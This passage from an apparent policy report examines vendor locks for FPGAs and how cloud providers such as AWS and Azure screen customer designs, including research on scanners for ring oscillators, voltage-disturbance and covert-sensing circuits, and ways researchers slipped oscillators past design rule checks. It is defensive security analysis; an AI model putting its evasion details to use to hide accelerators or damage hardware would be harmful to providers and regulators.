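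A single manufacturer key would make FPGAs easier to resell than locked EPYC processors in one respect, since every device of a type would accept the same signatures. A used device would work for any new owner whose designs the manufacturer agreed to sign. But the manufacturer could refuse, and it might have little commercial reason to sign designs for used devices that compete with its new ones.

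The processor fuses also show that a chip maker can keep its own key alongside a customer's. IOActive (2024), a security firm, describes a setting that stops a processor from starting with a BIOS signed with AMD's root key. AMD can apparently still sign firmware for machines whose makers don't use this setting, but it has no equivalent key for its FPGAs.

### Devices already sold

Manufacturers could extend a lock to some FPGAs already in use, but only with their owners' help. Owners can burn fuses without returning a device to the factory. Xilinx provides a Linux driver that can program a Versal device's eFUSEs, so a willing owner could burn the manufacturer's digest into many devices by running an update. An owner who objected could ignore the update, or burn a different digest first and permanently exclude the manufacturer.

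A manufacturer could hide the change in a routine software update, but it would be doing what AMD warned criminals might do. On Versal, burning the digest also makes signatures compulsory, so a device that had been running an unsigned design would fail the next time it started. That failure could be dangerous in a hospital scanner or a mobile base station.

Devices that already hold a customer's digest are harder still to convert. Zynq and Versal devices may have a free slot for the manufacturer's digest, but the customer's key would keep working until the customer revoked it. The customer would also have to get all its existing designs signed again. On an UltraScale+ FPGA without processor cores, the customer's digest occupies the only slot, so the manufacturer cannot add its own.

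A lock on UltraScale and UltraScale+ FPGAs already in use would also have to make encryption compulsory, because that is the remedy for the flaw in their signature check. AMD says customers who don't need secrecy don't have to handle the encryption key in any special way, so the remedy may work even if the device's owner knows the key.

A lock introduced now would apply mainly to new devices, and owners would keep many unlocked ones in service for years. People who wanted to run an accelerator without permission could buy used FPGAs, and their demand would push up the price of unlocked devices. As with EPYC processors, nobody can tell from the outside whether the fuses are blown, so buyers and inspectors would have to connect to a device to read its fuses.

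### How many designs the manufacturer would have to check

The signing workload depends mostly on how often developers rebuild their designs. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 developers each made five builds a day and that an automated scan took 90 seconds. The manufacturer would receive 500,000 designs a day, and scanning them would take 12,500 machine-hours. That would keep about 520 machines busy around the clock. If all the designs arrived in the same eight hours, the manufacturer would need about 1,560 machines to keep up.

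A large chip company could afford that. Generating the bitstreams would take more machine time. If it added ten minutes per design, the total would rise to about 96,000 machine-hours a day, or 4,000 machines running continuously.

Human review of every design would be impossible at this rate. At 30 minutes per design, it would take 250,000 hours a day, or more than 31,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Even if the scanner referred only 1% of designs to a person, reviewing those 5,000 designs a day would take more than 300 people. The cost of the service would therefore depend heavily on how often the scanner raised false alarms.

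The manufacturer could reduce the scanning load by exempting experimental builds. Most builds never go into a product, so each customer could have a limited number of development devices that accept unsigned designs. If only one build in 50 then needed a signature, scanning would occupy about ten machines. The manufacturer would have to keep the limit strict, because a buyer could otherwise order enough development devices to build a cluster of accelerators.

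The manufacturer would avoid nearly all of this work by certifying customers' keys or signing only the loader. It would sign one key per customer or one loader per release, but it would not examine the circuits.

### What a lock would cost users

The most immediate drawback would be slower development. A 90-second wait hardly matters after an hours-long build, but it is a nuisance for an engineer who makes small changes every few minutes. An outage of the signing service would be worse because it would stop every customer's work at once. Unlocked development devices would remove most of this delay, leaving only the wait for the final signature.

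Secrecy is a more serious problem. A netlist contains the whole circuit, and makers of missiles or encryption equipment may be legally barred from sending one to a supplier. Chip companies also use FPGAs to test new designs before manufacture, so a start-up developing an AI chip might have to show the design to AMD, which sells AI chips itself.

The best way to keep a customer's design from the manufacturer is to scan it on the customer's premises. A sealed machine there could examine the netlist, generate the bitstream and send the manufacturer only the hash and the scan result. An independent laboratory could do the same for several customers. But a customer with a private scanner could keep submitting disguised versions of an accelerator until one passed, so the machine would at least have to report how many designs it rejected.

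A vendor lock would also make one key extremely valuable. Today, a stolen key endangers one customer's products, but a thief with the manufacturer's primary key could approve designs for every device that accepted it. The manufacturer could stop this only by burning fuses in each device, and owners who benefited from the theft would have no reason to cooperate.

The manufacturer could limit the damage from a stolen key by using different primary keys for different product lines and years. It could keep each one offline in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without revealing the key, and use it only to approve secondary keys. Joint signing would protect customers from a thief who lacked the customers' keys, but it would not help a regulator if the thief and the customer were working together.

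Customers whose products last for decades worry about depending on the manufacturer. It might raise its prices, stop supporting an old device family or go out of business. Its government might order it to refuse signatures to customers in another country, which some regulators would see as the purpose of the lock. If the manufacturer stopped signing, a device would keep running designs it had already signed, but the owner could no longer fix faults in them. If the device also depended on an expiring licence, it would eventually stop working.

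Contracts could require the manufacturer to keep signing for a set number of years. A trusted third party could hold a spare key in case the manufacturer failed, although that would give thieves a second place to steal a key from. Customers already depend on the manufacturer for design software, and Altera's customers also need its signed firmware. They can keep using the versions they already have, but under this lock every new design would need the manufacturer's approval.

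Open-source design tools would be affected most if the manufacturer signed only bitstreams produced by its own software. Some of these tools generate bitstreams directly, using maps of the configuration bits that volunteers have worked out. The manufacturer could instead accept netlists in a published format from any tool and generate the bitstreams itself. Users could still choose their tools for the earlier steps but would lose control of bitstream generation.

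Exempting small devices would help more. Open-source tools are most complete for small FPGAs, which are also the ones hobbyists and students mostly use. A single small device can do little AI work, so a regulator would give up little by leaving small devices unlocked, unless someone connected a great many of them.

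## How Amazon screens customer designs before they run

Amazon already checks customers' netlists and generates the bitstreams itself for the FPGAs it rents out. A manufacturer would have to do the same under a vendor lock that controlled which circuits could run. Amazon's customers cannot load their own bitstreams, and a design that fails the checks is never loaded onto a chip.

### From F1 to F2

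Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents out computers that it calls instances. It opened a preview of F1, its first instances with FPGAs, on 30 November 2016, according to AIwire's *AWS Embraces FPGAs, ‘Elastic’ GPUs* (2016). F1 no longer operates, and an AWS expert reproduces the notice that set its retirement for 20 December 2025 in *help with f1 2xlarge instance launch*, a thread on Amazon's support forum. In the months before that, only customers who had used F1 between December 2023 and December 2024 could still start an F1 instance.

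The successor, F2, became generally available on 12 December 2024 (AWS, *Amazon EC2 F2 instances, featuring up to 8 FPGAs, are generally available*, 2024). F2 machines have from one to eight FPGAs. Each is an AMD VU47P, an UltraScale+ FPGA with 16 GB of fast memory and no processor cores (AWS, *Amazon EC2 F2 Instances*). AWS (2025) lists eight regions where customers can rent F2, from Virginia to Sydney, and recommends it for genomics, video and network acceleration.

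Much of the outside research on Amazon's screening concerns F1. *Denial-of-Service on FPGA-based Cloud Infrastructures* (La, Pham and colleagues, 2021) divides F1's protections into four layers: inspecting the design, generating the bitstream, restricting how customers load it, and monitoring the chip while it runs. AWS's documents describe the same four layers on F2, though some details differ.

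### One design's path through F2

Each F2 chip has two parts, the shell and a region for the customer's logic. The shell controls the PCIe connection to the rented computer, so a customer's circuit can exchange data with that computer only through the shell.

Suppose a customer wants to run the earlier voter circuit on F2. The circuit can no longer take its inputs a, b and c from pins, so the customer adds a small interface through which software on the rented computer can send the three bits and read back the result. The customer then builds the design against a specific version of the shell, either on Amazon's machines or their own. AWS says its own examples take 30 to 90 minutes to build. The build produces a placed and routed design checkpoint, and a script packs it into an archive with a manifest, a text file of details such as clock settings and ID numbers.

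From there the design goes through these steps:

1. The customer uploads the archive to Amazon's storage service and submits a request. According to AWS's *create-fpga-image*, the reply consists of two identifiers, one for managing the design within a region and one for loading it anywhere.
2. Amazon verifies that the checkpoint matches its SHA-256 hash, that the manifest is readable, and that the shell version, ID numbers and clock settings are allowed.
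3. Amazon runs design rule checks on the circuit. If one fails, the process stops and the customer can read the reason in a log.
4. Amazon generates the bitstream and packages it as an encrypted, signed file called an Amazon FPGA Image. The whole process can take hours for a large design, according to AWS's *Amazon FPGA Images (AFIs) Guide*.
5. The customer starts an F2 machine and enters a loading command with the second identifier. The command goes to Amazon through a management channel in the shell, which the customer's own software is not supposed to touch.
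6. As the design loads, Amazon validates it using ID numbers that the circuit presents to the shell.

Amazon does not share the finished bitstream with customers. A customer would need access to that file to change one bit of the voter's lookup table after approval, as in the earlier attack on a board's flash memory.

The FPGA's own signature check probably plays little part in this screening. AWS says the management connection stays up while images load and clear, which suggests that Amazon replaces only the configuration of the customer's part of the chip. The chip's RSA check does not work with such partial updates, so Amazon presumably verifies its signatures in its own systems. It can rely on them because its customers have no physical access to the boards.

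Controlling the loading channel also makes it easier to withdraw a design. A customer can delete an image or remove another account's permission to use it. Either step blocks new loads but does not stop copies that are already running. Amazon could also use the channel to refuse a design on all its machines without burning any fuses.

Customers can share an image with other accounts, make it public or sell access to it on Amazon's marketplace. The person running a design may therefore never have seen its netlist. A regulator investigating a design would need Amazon's records of the account that submitted it and the accounts that loaded it.

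### What Amazon refuses

Amazon rejects any design with a combinational loop, a path that leads from a lookup table's output back to its input without passing through a register. The simplest example is a table that inverts its input and has its output wired to that input. When the output is 1, the input is also 1, so the output changes to 0. The input is then 0, so the output changes back to 1. This circuit, called a ring oscillator, flips as fast as the signal can travel around the loop.

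La and colleagues say that ring oscillators switch at a few gigahertz, compared with a few hundred megahertz for ordinary FPGA designs. Each switch uses a little energy, and they estimate that a large FPGA filled with oscillators could in theory require more than a kilowatt, far more than the board can supply. A ring oscillator's speed also varies with voltage and temperature, so an attacker can use one as a sensor to spy on activity elsewhere in the equipment.

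The voter circuit passes this check because its output goes into a register and never returns to the table. But the rule also catches some harmless circuits, including certain random-number generators that rely on ring oscillators.

Amazon also refuses 15 named components in customer designs. AWS gives the general reason that this keeps the platform stable and customers' workloads reliable, and says the list follows a design advisory from AMD. The table groups the components by function and lists how a customer might misuse each group.

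| Refused components | What they do | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| ICAP_TOP, ICAP_BOT, MCAP | Give access to the configuration memory | Load a circuit that Amazon has not checked, or alter the shell |
| FRAME_ECC, STARTUP, USR_ACCESS | Check the configuration for errors, control start-up signals, read a value stored with the bitstream | Interfere with start-up or learn about the configuration |
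| MASTER_JTAG, BSCAN1 to BSCAN4 | Connect to the test and debugging port | Control parts of the chip outside the customer's region |
| DNA_PORT, EFUSE_USR | Read the chip's serial number and some of its fuses | Recognise a particular FPGA when renting it again |
| SYSMON | Measures temperature and voltage | Infer what a previous customer or nearby equipment was doing |
| DCIRESET | Resets the electrical matching of the pins | Disrupt the chip's external connections |

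Two of these groups, the configuration ports and the test port, are directly relevant to a vendor lock. A manufacturer that reviewed designs would also have to reject those that use the configuration ports, which software can easily find by searching for their names in the netlist. Engineers commonly burn eFUSEs through the test port, so a customer's circuit that could drive it might burn a key digest into Amazon's device, enabling the ransom attack that AMD warned about in 2022.

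Customers still need to debug their designs, so Amazon provides a virtual test port, virtual switches and virtual indicator lights, all of which work through the shell.

Amazon also will not create an image from a design that uses the chip's fast memory unless the customer has connected a monitor in the shell to the memory controller. If the monitor detects access to an undefined address, the shell resets that part of the memory and blocks it until the customer reloads the image.

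This is a small precedent for making customers include a control in their own circuits. The control works because the memory controller is a fixed block that every design must use to reach this memory. A regulator could not meter arithmetic as reliably, because customers could bypass the meter by building multipliers from lookup tables.

Amazon is more lenient about other faults. If a design misses its timing, meaning that some signals may arrive too late for the next clock tick, the build script warns the customer that the design may not work but still produces a file for submission. On F1, La and colleagues found that timing and power violations produced reports but did not stop Amazon from creating an image. The check on clock settings is also limited, because customers may generate clocks inside their designs that are faster than the 250 and 100 MHz clocks F2's shell supplies.

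AMD's design software provides the rules for the circuit itself. La and colleagues counted more than 5,000 design rule checks rated as errors or critical warnings in a 2019 version, and only three of them tested for combinational loops. The cloud provider decides which violations should block a design. By reusing AMD's checks, Amazon avoids writing its own but inherits their gaps. La and colleagues got several kinds of oscillator past the checks.

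### Why Amazon generates the bitstream itself

Amazon generates the bitstream from the same checkpoint it inspected, so a customer cannot submit the voter for inspection and then load something else. A manufacturer that both inspected the design and generated the bitstream would prevent this in the same way.

By generating the bitstream itself, Amazon also rules out circuits that no valid netlist can describe. Some combinations of switch settings inside an FPGA create a short circuit by connecting two outputs that are driving opposite values. AMD's software does not produce these combinations, but someone who edits a bitstream directly can. One short circuit draws a few milliamps, according to La and colleagues, which is harmless, but an attacker might create hundreds of thousands. At 3 milliamps each, 200,000 would draw 600 amps.

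La and colleagues could not attack F1 in this way because they had no means of loading an edited bitstream. The restricted loading commands help to prevent this by denying customers access to the stored image and the configuration port. In their tests, La and colleagues got around the design inspection and the monitoring, but not the block on edited bitstreams or the restricted loading commands.

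Neither layer checks whether the design is harmful, however. La and colleagues point out that any design that passes inspection will also get through bitstream generation and loading. So the provider can be confident that the circuit on the chip is the one it inspected, but a harmful circuit that the inspection misses will also be translated faithfully.

### Limits on a running design

Amazon's last layer acts on designs that are already running. La and colleagues observed a power warning at 85 watts on F1. At about 105 watts, the shell stopped the clocks it supplied to the customer's circuit, which halts ordinary logic and cuts its power use. If the chip reached 125 °C, a safety feature built into the FPGA shut it down and cut its connection to the rented computer.

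F2 also stops a design's input clocks if the design draws too much power, according to AWS's *Amazon FPGA Image (AFI) Management Tools*. AWS gives no wattage there and marks its guide to F2 power limits as "coming soon". The F1 figures may not apply, because F2 uses a different chip with its own fast memory. F2's chip belongs to the same UltraScale+ family, so it probably has a similar thermal shutdown.

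Power monitoring is too slow to be the main defence. La and colleagues estimate that a malicious circuit could go from a few watts to its maximum demand within nanoseconds, before any monitor could respond. Stopping the clocks also doesn't stop an oscillator that runs without a clock.

The F2 shell restricts data traffic as well as power. If the customer's circuit does not complete a request from the rented computer within eight microseconds, the shell ends the request and returns a dummy value, so a faulty design cannot leave the computer waiting forever. The shell also blocks transfers from the circuit to memory addresses that the rented machine does not support.

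All these measurements concern electricity and data transfers, so a video encoder could produce the same record as an AI accelerator. A usage meter on an FPGA has the same weakness.

### Microsoft and other cloud providers

Microsoft has a similar process for its NP-series machines, which contain one to four AMD Alveo U250 FPGA cards. Microsoft calls it attestation, although in computer security that word usually means proving to someone else what a device is running. Microsoft's *FPGA attestation for Azure NP-Series VMs (Preview)* describes how a customer uploads a netlist and the service validates it in three parallel phases. The service then returns log files, the bitstream, and a small file that points to Microsoft's private copy of the bitstream.

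Microsoft's customers, unlike Amazon's, receive the bitstream. But they load the design with the pointer file, so editing their copy of the bitstream should not change what runs on Azure. Microsoft also removes the card's management functions from the rented machine. It accepts submissions only from accounts it has authorised in advance, which gives it a chance to vet customers before it sees any designs.

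Microsoft rejects designs that connect to the card's network ports. This incidentally affects AI work, because customers can't link rented cards directly into a larger accelerator, as Microsoft did with its own FPGAs for Brainwave, and have to pass data through the host computers instead. The shell on Amazon's F2 also gives customers no direct network connection from the FPGA.

Microsoft's timings suggest that screening would take a manufacturer more machine time than the earlier estimate for a vendor lock, which allowed ten minutes per design for generating the bitstream. Attestation took about 30 minutes for a 300 MB netlist and an hour for a 1.6 GB one. If each of 500,000 designs a day occupied one machine for half an hour, screening would take 250,000 machine-hours a day, or about 10,400 machines running continuously. The true figure could be higher or lower, since the timings may include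 time spent in a queue and the three phases may run on separate machines.

When Microsoft's service adopted a 2021 version of the design software, Microsoft warned that a new design rule check might cause some previously working designs to fail. Designs that had already passed continued to work. A regulator could also add rules through an update to AMD's software, but would have to decide what to do about designs approved under the old rules. The provider could recheck those designs only if it had kept their netlists.

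Microsoft stopped selling new long-term reservations for the NP-series on 2 April 2026 and will shut the machines down on 31 May 2027. The replacements it suggests all use Nvidia GPUs.

In 2021, Alibaba, Huawei and Nimbix rented out the same FPGA model as F1, and La and colleagues reported that all three used AMD's design rule checks and a security system equivalent to Amazon's. This outside description is weaker evidence than the providers' own documents, and the companies may have changed their services since. But it suggests that inspection was already normal in the industry, probably because every provider faced the same risk to its equipment.

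### A check on safety that ignores purpose

Amazon and Microsoft have shown that a provider can require automated inspection and still run a commercial service. Customers submit complete netlists, wait up to several hours for approval and accept that some legitimate circuits will be rejected. This shows that some FPGA users will tolerate inspection, at least on rented devices.

The existing rules protect the provider's equipment and isolate customers from one another and from the shell, but they do not cover what the circuit computes. A governance rule would have to, which would require a much more demanding inspection. An AI accelerator consists mainly of arithmetic blocks, memory and registers that run on an ordinary clock, and it needs none of the components that Amazon refuses. Microsoft even lists machine-learning inference, the running of trained models, first among the uses of its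 NP-series.

The current rules are also easy to apply because each one describes a definite structure. Software can find a loop by following wires, or a forbidden component by its name, and then report exactly what the customer needs to fix. The term "AI accelerator" does not describe a definite structure, and whether software could recognise an accelerator anyway is a separate problem. A detailed error log would help customers correct their designs, but it would also show someone hiding an accelerator which features to disguise.

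Amazon screens designs because a damaged board or a crashed machine costs it money. An accelerator that stays within the power limits causes neither, and the customer running it pays rent like any other, so Amazon would also have little reason of its own to turn that customer away.

### Trusting the provider with the design

To use this system, customers have to reveal their designs to Amazon. For a company that sells accelerator designs, the netlist may be the most valuable thing it owns. Amazon's build script encrypts the checkpoint by default, but this does not keep the design secret from Amazon, whose tools have to process the circuit to check it and generate a bitstream.

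La and colleagues describe one way a provider could undo the encryption. Each netlist corresponds to exactly one bitstream, so the provider could generate the bitstream and work backwards from it to recover the netlist's logic functions. They conclude that encryption only obscures the design and that customers have to trust the provider. A start-up developing an AI chip may be as wary of Amazon as of AMD, since both design such chips.

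The same system protects customers from one another. A company can let thousands of users run its accelerator on F2 without giving any of them the netlist or bitstream. That would be much harder if it sent them a file to load on their own boards, so sharing the design with one large provider may be safer than distributing it to users.

Anyone who can afford an FPGA can avoid cloud screening entirely by buying one and running it themselves. AMD notes that Azure requires attestation for designs on the U250, but someone who installs the same card on their own premises does not need the Azure packages.

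## How well automated screening finds harmful circuits

Most of the evidence on how well screening works comes from university researchers who test their own scanners on circuits known to be harmful. These scanners are built to detect designs that could crash an FPGA, damage it or spy on its surroundings. None is built to detect AI accelerators, but the test results show what a provider can expect from automated inspection when the target is fairly well defined.

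### Why harmful circuits leave a trace

A circuit draws excessive power only if a great many of its wires switch very often. AMD's power estimator assumes by default that a signal changes in one clock tick out of eight, and La and colleagues report that malicious circuits can switch about 100 times faster than ordinary ones. To switch that fast, a circuit needs either a feedback loop that runs without a clock or logic that changes several times within each tick, both of which are visible in the netlist.

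A circuit can also do harm by disturbing the supply voltage, even when its total power is tolerable. *Checking for Electrical Level Security Threats in Bitstreams for Multi-Tenant FPGAs* (Gnad, Rapp and colleagues) gives the voltage drop as IR + L·dI/dt, where I is the current and R and L are the resistance and inductance of the supply wiring. The second term usually matters more in modern chips, so switching many circuits on at once disturbs the voltage more than running them steadily.

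Logic slows as the voltage falls. According to the same team's formula, a 10% drop lengthens a signal's delay by about 11%. A signal that normally takes 9.5 nanoseconds of a 10-nanosecond clock period would take almost 10.6, and the register at the end would store the wrong value. Enough of these errors crash the chip. An attacker who shares the chip with someone else's encryption circuit can also use the wrong results to work out that circuit's key.

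Covert sensing uses the same effect in reverse. An attacker can use a ring oscillator as a sensor by counting how often it flips in a fixed time. Another type of sensor sends a signal down a long chain of components and records how far it gets before the next clock tick. Gnad and colleagues built this second type on a small FPGA and used it to recover the key of an encryption circuit on the same chip after about 40,000 measurements.

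They reduce these attacks to a few properties that software can check.

| Harm | Feedback loops | Other sign in the netlist |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage disturbance | Many | A shared signal that switches the loops on and off |
| Sensing with an oscillator | One can be enough | An output that other logic reads |
| Sensing with a delay chain | None | Signals that arrive too late for the clock |

A team at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany built a checker that starts from the bitstream of a small Lattice FPGA, whose format outsiders have already worked out. The checker converts the bitstream back into a netlist, searches for loops, and runs a timing analysis to find late signals. On the team's test design, which combined two attacks, it found the oscillators' loops and the late path in about two minutes. The team tested the checker only on attacks it had reproduced itself and gives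 no accuracy rate.

The team also acknowledges that the checker raises false alarms. Designers often tell their software that a path may safely be late, for example where a signal passes between two parts of a circuit with different clocks. A bitstream does not contain those instructions, so the checker flags such paths in legitimate designs too.

### FPGADefender, from netlist to score

FPGADefender, a scanner from the University of Manchester, applies similar checks to the large AMD devices that cloud providers rent out. It can recover the netlist from a bitstream, and since 2021 it can also directly read a design checkpoint, the file Amazon's customers submit. It then treats the netlist as a graph, with components as nodes and wires as arrows between them.

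The most important check looks for feedback loops using Tarjan's algorithm, a standard method for finding cycles in a graph. The algorithm follows the connections between components and numbers the components in the order it reaches them. For each one, it records the lowest-numbered component that it can get back to. Suppose lookup table 1 feeds table 2, table 2 feeds table 3, and table 3 feeds table 1. When the algorithm reaches table 3, it finds a connection back to table 1, so it records that all three can get back to table 1 and reports them as a loop.

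The search stops at registers, because they hold a signal until the clock triggers them. FPGADefender also follows signals through other components that pass them on without a clock, but AMD's own loop checks did not do this thoroughly. The algorithm examines each component and wire only once, so its running time grows in proportion to the circuit's size.

FPGADefender makes several other checks:

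- It flags high fan-out, where one output drives a very large number of inputs. An attacker can use such a signal to switch thousands of circuits at once, or simply to waste power in the wiring. Ordinary reset signals may also have a high fan-out.
- It flags forbidden ports and wires. The provider can rule out particular components, whole areas of the chip, or wires that run close enough to someone else's circuit to pick up its signals.
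- It looks for switch settings that would cause a short circuit. Only a provider that accepts customers' bitstreams needs this check.
- It estimates the worst-case power that glitches could consume.

A glitch is a brief false output that occurs when a circuit's inputs change at slightly different times. For example, the voter's output should stay at 1 when its inputs change from 110 to 011, but if the first input falls before the third rises, the inputs are briefly 010 and the output dips to 0. A single glitch is harmless, but each one uses energy, and a six-input function can produce six in one clock tick. La and colleagues say that AMD's power estimator cannot reliably detect circuits that multiply glitches on purpose. In their comparison of current methods, they also mark design inspection as not yet able to catch these attacks, so checking for glitch circuits is probably less mature than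 the loop search.

Each check produces a score, and the provider sets the highest score it will accept. This gives the provider more choice than a pass-or-fail result, but the provider must also decide how many legitimate customers to turn away.

The first version of FPGADefender was too slow for large designs. La and colleagues rewrote it in a faster programming language, with more compact data structures and better search methods. They then compared the two versions on designs for the chip used in Amazon's F1.

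| Test design | Original version | 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| One ring oscillator on a nearly empty chip | 15 minutes | 40 seconds |
| A design filling about a third of the chip | 2 hours 37 minutes | 44 seconds |
| A design filling the chip | Unfinished after 30 hours | 90 seconds |

On the full chip, the new version was at least 1,200 times faster and needed about 5 GB of memory, which an ordinary laptop has. The 90 seconds per scan assumed in the earlier estimate of a manufacturer's workload is therefore realistic for a search of this kind. Building a large design takes far longer than scanning it, so scan time is no longer a good reason to leave these checks out.

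La and colleagues do not report how often FPGADefender misses harmful designs or flags harmless ones. They published a script that adds stricter loop checks to AMD's design software, and they say it detects every oscillator they tested on Amazon's machines.

### Ordinary-looking circuits with harmful effects

A search for loops cannot find harmful circuits that contain none. Encryption circuits are the best-known example. Because they mix data thoroughly, a small change at the input flips many bits further on, and a large bank of them can switch enough wires at once to disturb the voltage. They contain only standard logic, and many legitimate designs include them.

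In *Meta-Scanner*, Nassar, Krautter and colleagues tested four attacks made by slightly modifying standard circuits for two encryption algorithms, a hash function and an error-correcting code. Each crashed a test board in 12 to 167 microseconds. The most efficient used less than a fifth of the board's lookup tables.

Whether such a circuit does harm depends partly on the data it processes, which a netlist doesn't contain, and can also depend on what else is running. Nassar and colleagues made two of their attacks each too small to crash the board alone, but together they crashed it in 60 microseconds. In another test, a weakened attack succeeded after more than two minutes because a large, harmless design was running beside it. A scanner that examined each of these designs separately would have had to assess a risk that arose only when they ran together.

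Such combined attacks matter most if several customers share one FPGA. Alrahis, Nassar and colleagues say in *MaliGNNoma* (2024) that no cloud provider offered such sharing commercially, mainly because of security problems. Much of the research on screening aims to make sharing possible, so it covers some threats that Amazon F2 customers do not face today.

### Detectors that learn from examples

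Rules work best when screeners can define exactly what is forbidden. To detect attacks that resemble ordinary circuits, several teams have instead trained software on examples of harmful and harmless designs.

MaliGNNoma, a joint project of the Karlsruhe institute and New York University Abu Dhabi, requires the netlist, which it converts into a graph whose nodes are signals, constants and operations such as AND. It gives each node a code for its type. A graph neural network then replaces each node's current list of numbers, h, with MLP(h + the sum of its neighbours' lists), where MLP is a small neural network adjusted during training. After two rounds, each node's numbers reflect everything within two steps of it. The program adds up the numbers of all the nodes and classifies the whole design from the totals.

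Adding a third round cut the accuracy to 77%, because the nodes took in so much information from their neighbours that they became too similar. With two rounds, MaliGNNoma misclassified two of 115 netlists. It flagged one ordinary encryption circuit and failed to flag one oscillator. It recognised all 38 attacks based on modified encryption or hashing circuits, including seven hidden among harmless logic.

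MaliGNNoma can also highlight the part of the circuit that most influenced its decision, which would help a person check an alarm. For 70% of the designs, it reached the same classification from the highlighted part alone. MaliGNNoma does not screen for covert sensors, a task Alrahis and colleagues leave to timing analysis.

Meta-Scanner comes from some of the same researchers but works without the netlist. An AMD bitstream consists of many small units called frames. Meta-Scanner compares a design's frames with those of an empty design to measure how much of the chip the design uses and how repetitive it is. If a region has 1,000 frames, of which 600 are blank and 100 are unique, the design uses 400 frames and 300 of them are repeats.

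Simple attacks copy one small block thousands of times, so many frames in their bitstreams are identical. Attacks based on encryption circuits have fewer repeated frames but high estimated power consumption. Meta-Scanner combines five such measurements in a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the result. Reading the measurements from the bitstream takes 1.6 seconds, while placing and routing the design takes 27 minutes on average.

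Meta-Scanner sorts each design into one of three risk classes. The provider would refuse high-risk designs, run low-risk ones without restriction, and put at most one medium-risk design on each chip. A monitor could then identify which design to shut down if the voltage became unstable. This is a sensible way to handle large but ordinary-looking circuits, since nobody has to decide in advance whether the customer means harm.

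Other classifiers read the bitstream more directly. *Criticality Analysis of Ring Oscillators in FPGA Bitstreams* (Chaudhuri and Chakrabarty) splits each bitstream into 14 pieces and trains a classifier to recognise signs of oscillators in each. A neural network then examines the suspicious pieces to determine whether the oscillators are dangerous. *Real-time ML-based Defense Against Malicious Payload in Reconfigurable Embedded Systems* (Stahle-Smith, 2025) uses a simpler measure, how often each byte value occurs in the file. Its classifier looks for hardware Trojans, which are harmful additions hidden in an otherwise useful circuit, and runs on an inexpensive FPGA board in about three seconds.

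Rule-based screening can also work on bitstreams. *BRACE*, a project of the Information Sciences Institute in California, checks for settings that activate undocumented functions the manufacturer built into the chip. It traces any forbidden bits to the part of the design that set them. The project page gives no accuracy figures.

### Who needs to see the netlist

Cloud providers already receive netlists, so they gain little from a scanner that doesn't need them. Such a scanner would be more useful to a manufacturer that agreed to sign finished bitstreams under a vendor lock, or to an inspector who found an unfamiliar file on a device.

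Researchers disagree about whether scanning bitstreams protects customers' secrets better than scanning netlists. La and colleagues think it does. Alrahis and colleagues see little difference, because anyone with enough skill can turn a bitstream back into a netlist. Encrypting the bitstream would keep the design secret, but it would also prevent scanners from reading it.

*A Tenant Side Compilation Solution for Cloud FPGA Deployment*, by Panoff, Ahmed and colleagues, develops a cloud version of the on-premises scanning suggested earlier for a vendor lock. A sealed program from the provider would build the bitstream on the customer's computer, test it and encrypt it, using the bitstream's hash as one of the keys. It would then send the provider that hash combined with a hash of the test results. The provider knows what results an acceptable design should give, so it can recover the bitstream's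 hash only if the design has passed. A security component on the FPGA would use the recovered hash to unlock the design, and the provider would never see the unencrypted file.

This would answer some of the objections to sending a secret design to Amazon or AMD, but it depends on tamper-resistant hardware in the customer's computer as well as on the FPGA. Panoff and colleagues also want customers to learn as little as possible about the rules, because an attacker who knows them can design around them.

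### How far to trust the accuracy figures

The learned detectors report accuracies of 96% or more, while the two rule-based scanners have no measured accuracy at all.

| Detector | Needs the netlist? | Designs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnad and colleagues | Recovers it from the bitstream | Reproduced attacks only | No accuracy rate |
| FPGADefender (La and colleagues) | Yes, or recovers it from the bitstream | Three in the speed test | No accuracy rate |
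| MaliGNNoma (Alrahis and colleagues) | Yes | 115 | 98.24% accuracy; 1 false alarm in 47 harmless designs, 1 miss in 68 harmful ones |
| Meta-Scanner (Nassar and colleagues) | No | 475 | 97.9% accuracy; false alarms and misses of about 2% or less in each risk class |
| Chaudhuri and Chakrabarty | No | 306, including 92 for testing | 100% accuracy in detecting oscillators, 96.55% in picking out dangerous ones |
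| Stahle-Smith | No | 122 | 0.8% false alarms, 2.86% misses |

These samples are small. One false alarm in 47 designs is a rate of about 2%, but the true rate could easily be as low as 0.1% or as high as 11%. Alrahis and colleagues also tried many versions of their network on the same 115 netlists and reported the best result, which is probably somewhat better than the network would achieve on new designs.

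The test designs also resemble the training designs. To test MaliGNNoma, the team removed one netlist at a time, trained the network on the rest and classified the missing one. But 21 of the 68 harmful netlists were versions of one type of oscillator, so the training set for each of those 21 included the other 20. Stahle-Smith's samples all came from two families of circuit, an encryption core and a serial port.

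In a harder test, Nassar and colleagues removed every design containing a particular basic circuit from the training set, then checked whether Meta-Scanner could still classify those designs. It usually could. For example, after training on other encryption-based attacks, it recognised one it had never seen. But its accuracy fell sharply on attacks that worked in a new way, including some that used no lookup tables. This is the best available evidence on how a learned detector would cope with an inventive attacker, and it suggests that the detector would recognise variations on known attacks much better than new kinds of attack.

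None of the teams tested its detector on a collection of real customers' designs. Nassar and colleagues say they could not get any, because the products on Amazon's marketplace are either simple components or finished systems that don't expose the circuit. Like Alrahis and colleagues, they instead used published benchmark circuits, such as filters, processors, Bitcoin miners and neural networks, and counted them all as harmless. The bitstreams that Chaudhuri and Chakrabarty call "real-world" also implement benchmark circuits and freely available components. La and colleagues came closest to a realistic design size, with a circuit that filled a data-centre chip, but they used it to measure speed.

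Comparisons between the tools are even less reliable. Both Karlsruhe papers report that their detector beats its rivals, but the researchers did not run most of the rival tools. They assumed each tool would catch every attack its makers said it could and miss all the others. By this method, MaliGNNoma scores 83.6% on Meta-Scanner's designs, compared with the 98.24% it achieved on its own designs. The gap comes entirely from which attacks each team included.

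Even if the published error rates held up in practice, most alarms would be false, because nearly all of a cloud provider's customers are presumably honest. In MaliGNNoma's test set, by contrast, more than half of the netlists were harmful. Suppose one design in 1,000 is harmful, and a scanner misses 2% of harmful designs and flags 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 designs, it would catch 98 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag 1,998 others, so only about one alarm in 21 would be genuine.

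Under a vendor lock, the same 2% false alarm rate would require more than 600 reviewers, twice the earlier estimate for reviewing 1% of designs. A manufacturer could rely on a scanner of this quality alone only if it exempted most experimental builds or accepted that more harmful circuits would be missed.

### Legitimate circuits that look harmful

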